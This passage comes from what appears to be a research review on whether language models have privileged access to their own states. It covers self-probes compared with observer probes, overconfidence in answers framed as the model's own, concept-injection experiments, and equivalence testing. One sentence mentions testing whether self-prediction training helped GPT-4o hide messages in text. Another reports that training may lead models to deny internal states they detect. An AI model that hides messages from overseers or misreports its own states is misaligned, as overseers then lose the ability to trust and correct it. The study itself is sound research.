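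In a hypothetical example, a target model and an observer model answer 1,000 factual questions, and each predicts whether the target's answers are correct. On 800 questions, the models are either both right or both wrong, and each predicts the target's result with 75% accuracy. On the other 200, the target's predictions are 60% accurate and the observer's are 52% accurate. Averaging over all 1,000 questions reduces this 8-point gap to 1.6 points, with the target at 72% and the observer at 70.4%.

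| Questions | Target's correct predictions | Observer's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 800 agreed | 600 | 600 |
| 200 disputed | 120 | 104 |
| All 1,000 | 720 (72.0%) | 704 (70.4%) |

An advantage of 8 points on the disputed questions shrinks to 1.6 points overall, which a researcher could easily mistake for a tie.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the disputed questions separately. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. The experiment had four steps:

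1. Each model answered all the questions, and the researchers recorded whether it was right.
2. They ran each model on the questions alone and saved the hidden state at the last token, in every fifth layer.
3. For each target, they trained probes to predict its results. A self-probe read the target's hidden states, and an outside probe read another model's.
4. They compared the probes on all the questions, and then only on those where one of the two models was right and the other wrong.

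For example, one probe used Llama's hidden states to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, and another used Gemma's hidden states to predict the same thing. Both were trained on the same record of Llama's right and wrong answers.

On all the questions together, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe had a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, which suggests that they were more informative about questions in general. On the disputed factual questions, the self-probe was better by a statistically significant margin in all nine combinations of model and question set. On the mathematical problems, the self-probes had no such advantage, and on one set the outside probe was often better.

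The researchers put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is a share of the remaining room for improvement:

gap closed = (self-probe AUC − outside AUC) / (1 − outside AUC)

If the outside probe has an AUC of 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the self-probe has closed 5% of the gap to a perfect score, but its AUC is only 2.5 points higher. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside source, the three original models' advantages ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine remained significant.

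These figures also imply that both probes were often close to chance on the disputed questions. For Llama on TriviaQA, the outside probe's AUC works out at about 0.49 and the self-probe's at about 0.50. The scores are averages over layers, including early ones with little relevant information. At the best layers, the self-probe's advantage ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. Even so, the private signal would be little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

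The advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model, and then grew, as one would expect if the signal came from retrieving facts. In another test, the researchers replaced each question with a sentence that only listed its names and nouns. Probes on the target's own hidden states kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets, so they may have largely been detecting how familiar the model was with the people and things in the question. Models trained on different text could differ in which names are familiar to them, whereas a hard calculation is probably hard for all of them. That would explain the contrast between facts and mathematics, although the researchers have not tested whether familiarity causes it.

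### Does the selection handicap the outside probe?

Choosing the disputed questions may put the outside probe at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain a signal of whether Gemma will answer correctly. Since the two models usually succeed or fail together, a probe trained to predict Llama's success from Gemma's hidden states will learn to rely on that signal. But on a disputed question, Gemma's result is always the opposite of Llama's, so a more accurate signal about Gemma will make the probe's predictions about Llama worse. Llama's self-probe does not have this problem.

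In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues address the related concern that disputed questions are harder to predict, and that this difficulty might favor self-probes. They answer that difficulty should reduce the accuracy of both kinds of probe to a similar degree, whereas the outside probes lost much more. This is a reasonable reply about difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a handicap caused by the selection, which would also hurt the outside probes more.

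As a precaution, the researchers trained the probes on all the questions, because an outside probe trained only on disputed ones could succeed by reversing the other model's signal. This removes a bias in favor of the outside probe but leaves a bias against it.

The results for Llama and Qwen on all the questions suggest that the selection does matter. Their self-probes had no lead overall, whereas the target in the invented example keeps a small one. The selection hurts the outside probes on disputed questions, but they must have made up for this on agreed ones, where the other model's result always matches the target's and its signal therefore helps.

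The handicap probably does not account for the whole finding. It would be unlikely to arise unless a model's hidden states contained more information about its own success than about another model's, which is itself model-specific information. Ashuach and colleagues also selected the mathematical problems in the same way and found no self-advantage on them, so the method does not automatically produce one. These models most likely contain some private information about which facts they know, but less than the comparison on disputed questions suggests.

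Kadavath and colleagues had already looked at disputed questions in 2022. When they limited their second experiment to questions on which A and B differed, the results were similar to those on all the questions, and only B had a lead. Their observers would have had the same handicap, which makes A's lack of a lead more notable. A fairer test would use questions on which a group of other models disagree, whether or not the observer got them right. It would also need an observer nearly identical to the target, like the seed variants in the grammar experiments, to separate self-access from similarity.

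### Information a model contains and information it reports

A successful self-probe does not satisfy the two-clause test, because it does not show that the model can report what the probe reads. The positive result that Ashuach and colleagues got by reading the hidden states of three models is therefore compatible with the negative result that Moran and Whiting got by asking 20 models for a yes or no. A model could contain a private signal about its knowledge and still give answers that reflect only how hard a question looks.

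Moran and Whiting found direct evidence that models neglect available information when they judge whether they can answer a question. They trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the text a model wrote while making this judgment, such as the text's length and the frequency of words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted the model's correctness better than the model's own judgment did. On the legal questions, a Gemini Flash model's judgments had an AUC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance, while the classifier reached 0.788. The classifier had the advantage of learning from graded examples. Anyone can read the text, so this information is not privileged, but the model made little use of it in its final yes or no.

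A model's reported confidence can also change when the relevant knowledge does not. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented the same answers to MMLU questions either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct, using three methods.

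Across six open models, average confidence was 15.8 to 26.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. For GPT-5.2, the increase was 7.6 to 22.2 points. The models were usually overconfident already, so this worsened their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it.

In the main experiment, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so three out of four were wrong. A model with good access to its own knowledge would have reason to doubt an answer it would not have given. Instead, the models became more confident in answers that were merely labeled as theirs. Their average confidence in the four options, only one of which could be right, added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When the answers came from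 the user, the totals were between 135% and 243%.

This experiment had no observer, so it does not measure privileged self-access, but it shows that a model's stated confidence depends heavily on how the conversation presents an answer. If models contain a weak private signal like the one Ashuach and colleagues found, an effect of this size could easily hide it.

Fine-tuning might teach a model to use such a signal in its answers. The predictors that Xiao and colleagues trained had the chance to learn this, and their self-advantage was at most about 0.01. But the researchers scored them on all the MMLU questions, which include mathematics as well as facts, and models often agree on the answers. Scoring the same predictors only on factual questions on which other models disagree would show whether they had learned to report something about themselves that an observer could not predict.

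## Models' reports about their own internal states

Some researchers have asked models about things inside the system instead of about its answers or habits. They have asked about three things: the temperature setting, labels computed from hidden states, and concepts that the researchers inserted into hidden states. Cues in the text, which an observer can also read, can explain models' reports about temperature and their successful predictions of computed labels. Inserting a concept doesn't change the text that precedes the model's reply, yet some models detect the concept.

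### Sampling temperature

Software applies the temperature after the model's last layer has finished. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

If a model gives one token 90% and another 10% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 99 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 75 to 25 at temperature 2. The temperature never enters the model's computation, so the model, like an observer, has to infer it from the sampled tokens. The model may have one advantage over an observer, because it could compare the tokens with the probabilities it gave them. A sentence full of tokens to which it gave low probabilities would suggest a high temperature.

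Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a Gemini model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection because their definition requires only that a report be accurate and partly caused by the internal state it describes.

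Song and colleagues suspected that models reporting their own sampling temperature were judging how creative their sentence was. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. Each model answered every prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

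The comparison with observers mentioned earlier, in which no model beat chance, used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. The model that wrote each sentence judged its own temperature immediately afterward, and then all four models judged it from the prompt and the sentence.

The design made chance-level accuracy likely. Low and high temperatures were equally common, so a model that answers "high" to every crazy sentence and "low" to every factual one will be right half the time on each. Only the neutral sentences, a third of the total, left much room for a model to judge its own temperature better than another predictor could. The experiments are good evidence that the elephant test measures a sentence's style. A stronger test of privileged access would drop the adjectives and use a setting in which at least one predictor beats chance.

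### Labels computed from hidden states

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) chose a target that does exist inside the model. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, they tested whether models could predict labels computed from their own hidden states:

1. They ran a model on first-person statements from a collection about ethics, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and saved its hidden states.
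2. They picked a direction in the space of hidden states and calculated how far along it each statement lay. Some directions came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations. Others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states varied most.
3. They split the values into two groups and used the groups as labels.
4. In a new conversation, they showed the model labeled statements and asked it to label another one.

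The models did well at predicting labels computed from their hidden states, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the models could monitor those states. But such a label may also be obvious from the statement itself. If the statements with one label mostly describe ethical violations, a model only has to recognize bad behavior to assign that label.

Singh and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. For the labels from the ethics probe, they shuffled the ethical ratings before training the probe. The resulting direction had no connection to ethics, but every hidden state still had a definite value along it, so a model that could read its hidden states could in principle learn to predict the new labels. Accuracy was well above chance with the original labels, but with the new ones it fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

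For the principal components, the researchers trained probes on "layer 0", the encodings of a statement's words before any layer has processed them. These probes matched or exceeded the model's accuracy when trained on as many labeled statements as the model saw in its prompt, so the labels were predictable from the words alone.

The layer-0 result is easier to interpret. It means the original successes did not require self-access. The shuffled-label result is evidence against a general ability to read any direction in the hidden states, but a model might still have access to some of its states without being able to read an arbitrary direction it has never had a use for. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that another version of the task could still require privileged access.

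They raise the same objection to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. In that study, models answered questions that came with a false claim, such as "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The true answer is Paris. The researchers measured how strongly the model's hidden states encoded each city while it answered. They copied the hidden states one at a time into another prompt, "Sure, I will tell you about x", in place of the x, and let the model continue. They call their measure belief dominance:

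belief dominance of a city = hidden states whose continuations mention it / (layers × steps in the answer)

They divided the scores into three levels. After 30 labeled examples, the model had to predict the level for new questions.

Singh and colleagues trained probes on only the layer-0 encodings of two names from the prompt, either the subject and the false answer (George Auriol and London) or the true answer and the false answer (Paris and London). The table gives the probes' accuracy when the three levels were equally common, so chance accuracy was 33%.

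| Model and quantity | Model's prediction | Probe on subject and false answer | Probe on both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

When the levels occurred at their natural frequencies, the models scored between 42% and 54% and the probes between 48% and 57%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes detect how often a name occurs in text, which affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how easily a prompt overrides it.

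The comparison shows that much of the answer can be predicted from the names, so a score of 39% to 47% is poor evidence that a model is monitoring its beliefs. It does not show that an observer with equal evidence would do as well as the model, because the probes trained on 450 questions and the models were given only 30 examples.

### Controlling a hidden state

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could change their hidden states on request. When the researchers told a model to imitate statements with one label, its hidden states moved in the matching direction. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model writing a kind sentence will have hidden states typical of kind sentences, whether or not it has any access to them.

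Aoki and colleagues adopted a strict criterion for privileged access. The model must be able to access a quantity because its internal states encode it, and someone who sees only the model's input and output must be unable to recover that quantity reliably. They told the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score, without telling it what the score measured. After each turn, a probe measured a property of the hidden states, such as positive sentiment, and returned a score from 0 to 100. A higher score meant a more positive hidden state in one condition and a less positive one in another. In a third condition, the scores were random.

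The study covered four Llama and Qwen models, three sets of sentences and five layers. It measured the probe's output and the model's own verdict on the sentence, such as "positive" or "negative". A model with control should end up with higher values under normal scoring than under reversed scoring. This difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons, but it was small in all of them and inconsistent across models and data. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45 and the larger Qwen3-32B for only 6. The sentiment sentences accounted for 24, and a set of true and false statements for 8.

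Forty-five significant results are more than chance would produce, so the feedback had some effect. But the model also processes the scores as text. A run of high scores could make its hidden states more positive, as praise in the prompt might, and low scores could make them more negative. For a sentence that already leans positive, this alone would produce the predicted difference. The probe's output on the sentiment sentences rose under all three kinds of scoring, including random scoring, so many of those sentences may have come to lean positive.

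The study tests control, which may be harder than reporting. Aoki and colleagues also point out that a model could fail their test and still have the ability.

### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided the problem of cues in the text by changing hidden states directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he recorded a Claude model's hidden state after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread. He then added it to the model's hidden states at one layer while the model read a different prompt:

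new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × pattern

The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so an observer who saw only this text could only guess whether one had occurred. Lindsey also required the model to report the injection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could infer the injection from its own reply. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheaters for no apparent reason, and only then changed its answer.

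Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. If half the trials have an injection, a model that detects 20% of them and makes no false claims is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for an observer who guesses. Unlike the self-advantages in predicting behavior, this 10-point self-advantage can't come from the observer being too different from the target.

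Other models did worse. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals often reported injections that had not happened. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, reported injections no more often when one had happened than when none had.

Lindsey checked two simple explanations for Claude's reports of detecting injected patterns. The patterns might merely have made "yes" more likely, but they did not produce wrong answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude might also have claimed a detection so that it could talk about the concept, but it still detected 18% of injections when invited to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing.

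In another experiment, Lindsey put a random word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often when he injected the pattern for "bread" into the hidden states before the word appeared, but not when he injected it afterward. The conversation's text was the same in each case, so Claude's answer depended partly on something a reader could not see. Accepting the word was wrong, because Claude had not chosen it, so private information can evidently make a self-report less accurate.

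These experiments are the clearest evidence so far of privileged self-access, but the evidence is narrow. Most injections went undetected. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept. He cautions that injected patterns never occur in normal use, so it is unclear how far the ability extends to states that arise naturally.

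### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection ensures privileged access, but question what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, a model could succeed by detecting something odd without detecting that anyone had changed its hidden states. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the hidden states alone and used text, such as "You are obsessed with X," to push the model toward a concept.

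The table shows how often three models reported an injection when their only options were "injection" and "no injection".

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a strange prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms, but they also reported injections after many of the strange prompts.

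This answer could have been a reasonable choice between two poor options, so the researchers added a third, "prompt manipulation". Qwen3-32B then mostly answered that nothing had happened. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and favored "injection".

| What happened | Llama said "nothing" | Llama said "injection" | Llama said "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
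| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, because Llama labeled injections "prompt manipulation" almost as often as it labeled them correctly. But when Llama reported something, its answer was "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a prompt manipulation. These rates varied widely between concepts, so they are only weak evidence that Llama could distinguish the two.

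The choice of layer may have added to the confusion. The researchers used the layer at which each model answered most accurately, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. Adding a concept this early in the model may be much like adding words to the prompt. Lindsey's best layer was far deeper. Singh and colleagues could not test his models because researchers outside Anthropic cannot change those models' hidden states.

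The prompt-only trials do not remove the self-advantage in Lindsey's experiment. The model sometimes notices an injection, while an observer can read a strange prompt but has no evidence of an injection. The trials do challenge the description of this ability as awareness of an intervention. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing a change with an internal cause can itself be introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change and does not just translate it directly into an answer.

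### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Lindsey had counted a trial as successful only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept, but Lederman and Mahowald scored the two separately. At the best layer for detection, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

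When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect related guesses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

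How, then, do they sometimes get the concept right? An injected pattern also makes a model more likely to talk about its concept, so the right word may simply slip out. Three further experiments support this explanation:

- **A hint in the conversation.** The researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept, for example "Bread." At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest increase in detection was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%. There were still no false alarms, so the stray word was not enough to make the models report an injection.
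- **Stopping the injection early.** When the researchers injected the pattern only while Qwen read the prompt, it detected about as many injections as before. At later layers, it mentioned the concept much less often.
- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer, as if the injection needed time to displace "apple".

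Detecting the concept counts as a self-advantage because it gives the model information that an outsider lacks. Naming the concept may require no self-access beyond a tendency to say a particular word, and an observer can also guess the concept once the model starts talking about bread.

Injections can make models agree to other odd claims, which complicates tests of whether they detect the injections. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had. Lederman and Mahowald therefore based their later experiments on layers where this was rare. Even there, with one setting, Qwen agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It agreed more often that it had received an injection itself at the same layers, so a bias toward "yes" explains part of the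 effect but probably not all of it.

Other replications also had mixed results. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, describe two experiments by Godet on Mistral-22B. In one, injections shifted the model's answer toward "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. In the other, which did not involve a yes-or-no answer, the model still detected injections better than chance. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Hahami and colleagues (2025) also found a general shift toward "yes" that could not explain success on a harder task with ten sentences.

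### How a model detects an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, using 500 concepts. They broke down the activity of its layers into many small components, called features, and traced how an injection led to a "yes":

1. In the layers just after the injection, the added pattern activates features that the researchers call evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of these, and each responds to changes in a particular direction. Some are specific to a topic, such as geological terms for the concept "granite".
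2. The evidence carriers suppress features in later layers, called gates, which normally push the model to answer "no".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can report an injection.

To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but reset the main gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the activity an injection would produce, Gemma reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore help cause the report.

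The experiments also support the view that detection and identification are separate. To measure identification alone, Macar and colleagues started Gemma's reply with the statement that it had detected a thought, and let it complete the sentence with a concept. Resetting the gates reduced its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection was best when the injection was in the middle layers, while identification measured this way was best when the injection was near the last layer.

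The mechanism is hard to reconcile with a simple bias toward "yes". If detection depended on how far a pattern pointed in a single "yes" direction, Gemma could not detect both a pattern and its opposite. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the other. Gemma detected both in 23.3% of the pairs.

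It is not yet known whether the same gates respond to an odd prompt. Measuring them during Singh and colleagues' prompt-only trials would show whether Gemma uses one mechanism for both odd prompts and injections, or has a separate one for injections that its answers do not reflect.

The ability seems to come from later training. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about as often in trials without one (42.3%) as in trials with one. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B have published versions from each stage of its training. The first version to distinguish injected from normal trials came after the stage that trained the model to prefer one of two responses over the other. Training only on examples of good responses did not produce the ability.

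Later training also seems to hide some of the ability, perhaps by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that produces refusals, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Evidence from the middle layers also suggests that models' answers understate what they detect. Researchers can estimate which answer a model is leaning toward at a given layer by converting that layer's hidden state into token probabilities. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times those in normal trials. The signal then faded toward the output. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fading in another Qwen model. Macar and colleagues note that this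 model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when accurate information about how introspection might work in language models was added to the prompt.

Training can make such reports much more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2026), in *Steering Awareness*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect injections. On concepts it had not seen in training, the model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues object that fine-tuning may create a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an existing ability.

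That objection applies less to a smaller change that Macar and colleagues made to Gemma. They left its weights alone and trained a single list of numbers, which they added at one layer in every trial. This raised detection of 100 new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Detection was still best for injections at roughly the same layers as before, which suggests that the addition mainly strengthened a mechanism Gemma already had.

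## What equal prediction shows about a model's access to itself

When a model and an observer predict the model's behavior equally well, it is tempting to conclude that the model has no privileged self-access. The argument has two premises:

1. If a model had privileged self-access to a fact, it would predict that fact better than an observer.
2. The model does not predict the fact better than an observer.

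Therefore, the model has no privileged self-access to that fact.

The conclusion that a model lacks privileged access to itself follows from the premises, but either premise can be false. A model may have private information that doesn't help it predict its own behavior better than another model can, and an experiment may miss an advantage that exists.

Ashuach and colleagues describe a hidden state as combining public information, which any model could get from the question, and private information, such as whether the model has recalled a fact. Privileged self-access requires the private information. But a prediction test measures only accuracy, which also depends on how the researchers ask, what the observer knows and how skilled each model is.

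### Information that the question does not draw out

For most of the models that Binder and colleagues tested, a self-advantage appeared only after training. Testing those models only before training would have produced a null result. That result would have been correct if training created the ability. But if training only taught the models to answer an unfamiliar kind of question, they already had the information, and the null result would have missed it.

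The result can also depend on when researchers run the test. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that during training, models' ability to describe themselves faithfully lagged far behind their performance on the decisions they were learning to make, then emerged sharply. A test during the lag would have found poor self-reports from a model that already made good decisions.

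The models in the grammar experiments may have shown no advantage because the question was unfamiliar, since Song, Hu and Mahowald did not train them to report on their own probabilities. To control for this, *Would this change your answer?* trained the target and the observer on the same examples before comparing them. It still found no advantage for the target, so an unfamiliar question is unlikely to explain that result.

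Another control is to ask a model about its behavior in several ways. *Strangers to Themselves* asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The model answered 0% for every exam subject, so its answers could not reflect the differences between subjects. When models were instead asked which of two situations would produce a behavior more often, their answers had an average correlation of 0.22 with actual behavior, compared with 0.04 for direct questions.

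The direct question had therefore not elicited everything the models could predict. But asking directly about AI agents in general produced a correlation of 0.16, so much of the gain probably came from general knowledge that the models did not apply to themselves. The researchers also asked models how many statements on a list were true of them, without asking which ones, but this did not help where direct questions had failed.

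### An observer with its own private signal

Two friends who like the same food can predict each other's orders by asking themselves what they would choose. If each predicts the other's orders as well as the other predicts her own, their tastes are similar, but they may still know their own tastes.

When the task is to predict whether an answer will be right, a model's private signal about its own success could also work for other models, because models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues give two explanations for why Gemma's hidden states were so useful for predicting whether Llama and Qwen would be right. Gemma may represent the public features of a question especially well, or it may have a private signal of this kind. Both explanations predict the same result when researchers score all the questions together.

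One control is to score only questions on which models disagree, although this can put the observer at a disadvantage. Another is to use an observer that does not answer questions. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Probes on the target's hidden states did only slightly better than these on factual questions, and no better on mathematical problems. Much of the useful information is therefore available without trying to answer the question. The control is imperfect because an embedding model also learns facts from its training text and may encode which names are familiar.

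In the "Are you sure?" test, GPT-4o may also have used its own reaction to predict Llama's. Researchers could test for this with questions on which only one of the two models changes its answer. If GPT-4o still predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, it could not be relying on its own reaction.

### A more capable observer

A skilled observer can make up for its lack of private information. Suppose that a model's accuracy depends on its general skill at prediction and on how predictable the target is, and that it gets a bonus for self-access when it predicts itself. For two models, A and B, the target's predictability cancels out:

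A's lead in predicting A = (A's skill − B's skill) + bonus

B's lead in predicting B = (B's skill − A's skill) + bonus

The average of the two leads is the bonus from self-access, and half the difference between them is the gap in skill. In the main experiment by Binder and colleagues, Llama led by 16.7 points and GPT-4o by 12.8, so the bonus is about 15 points and Llama was the better predictor by about 2. This calculation assumes that skill and self-access have effects that add, and that self-access helps both models equally.

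Binder and colleagues report figures for the "Are you sure?" test only with Llama as the target. Llama trailed GPT-4o by 2 points in predicting its own behavior. If the two models were equally skilled at this kind of prediction, self-access gave Llama no benefit. But if GPT-4o were 10 points better at it, self-access would have added 8 points to Llama's score. Repeating the test with GPT-4o as the target would separate these possibilities.

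The same problem affects one comparison in *Strangers to Themselves*. Given the same records, Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed the targets by 0.10 in correlation (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), so the targets clearly did worse. But Sonnet may have read the records more skillfully. Scoring each model's answers against both its own and other models' behavior controls better for skill, and the self-advantage on that measure was only 0.02.

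### A question about the wrong state

Aoki and colleagues illustrate privileged access with hunger, which people can feel without watching their own behavior. But a hungry person may be no better than a nurse at estimating their own blood sugar, and equal accuracy on that task would not show that the person cannot feel hunger.

The grammar experiments may have been the wrong test of self-access, because they compared answers about English with string probabilities. The temperature experiments almost certainly were, since software applies the temperature after the model has finished its computation. This is less certain for experiments on general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* notes that some stable differences between models may be impossible for a model to report about itself.

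To exclude this explanation, researchers need to show that the state is present when the model answers and that the answer could depend on it. They could find the state with a probe and then ask the model about it. Better still, they could change the state and see whether the answer changes, as in the concept-injection experiments.

After any null result, a defender of self-access can say that the model has access to some other state. This reply is worth little unless the defender names the state and predicts the result of testing it.

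### How large an advantage the data could hide

The second premise is that the model has no advantage in predicting itself, but an experiment only estimates that advantage. In the "Are you sure?" test, Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%, so Llama's estimated advantage is −2 percentage points. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of test questions.

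Suppose the test had 200 questions for each model, and treat the two sets of predictions as independent samples. (The number is an assumption for illustration.) The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples, is

√(0.745 × 0.255 / 200 + 0.765 × 0.235 / 200) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it runs from −10.4 to +6.4 points. With 1,000 questions each, it would run from −5.8 to +1.8.

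Both intervals include zero, so neither difference would be significant in an ordinary test. But only the larger sample would rule out a self-advantage of 6 points. Both would rule out an advantage as large as the 17 points that Llama had on short answers.

A better analysis would take into account that both models made predictions about the same questions. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, Llama alone was right on 18 and GPT-4o alone was right on 22. The estimate is still −2 points, but the interval narrows to between −8.2 and +4.2.

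These intervals don't include variation between training runs, which can matter as much as the number of questions. In a separate test of whether self-prediction training helped GPT-4o hide messages in text, Binder and colleagues found a one-point gain on 4,000 samples. They did not count it as an improvement, partly because another fine-tuning run might have given a different result.

An experiment may also have little to detect in the first place. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of a model's behavior is specific to that model:

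model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the target's behavior and the average behavior of other models. The ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given random measurement error. If r were 0.60 and c were 0.75, the share would be 1 − 0.64, or 36%. The share ranged from about 4%, on the test of which exam subjects are hard, to about 97%, on tests of whether AI agents break the policies they must follow.

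### Equivalence testing

A small enough study will usually find no significant difference, whatever the truth. Equivalence testing avoids this problem by making researchers show that any advantage is small:

1. Before they collect data, the researchers choose the smallest self-advantage that would matter, called the margin.
2. They take as their starting assumption that the true advantage is at least that large.
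3. If the data would be improbable under this assumption, they reject it and conclude that any advantage is smaller than the margin.

To show that two models are equivalent, researchers must also reject the possibility that the observer leads by the margin or more. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin on both sides. The table applies a margin of 5 points to the example, again treating the samples as independent.

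| Questions per model | 95% interval | 90% interval | Rules out a 5-point self-advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10.4 to +6.4 | −9.1 to +5.1 | No, narrowly |
| 1,000 | −5.8 to +1.8 | −5.2 to +1.2 | Yes |

Even with 1,000 questions, the models would not count as equivalent, because GPT-4o could still be slightly more than 5 points ahead. Only the upper limit matters for the second premise.

The right margin depends on the purpose. A developer who is deciding whether to ask the model or an observer might not care about a 2-point advantage. But no margin can establish that models have no privileged self-access at all, because every margin leaves room for a smaller advantage. Smaller margins also require more questions. To narrow the 95% interval in the example to one point on each side, the researchers would need about 14,200 questions for each model.

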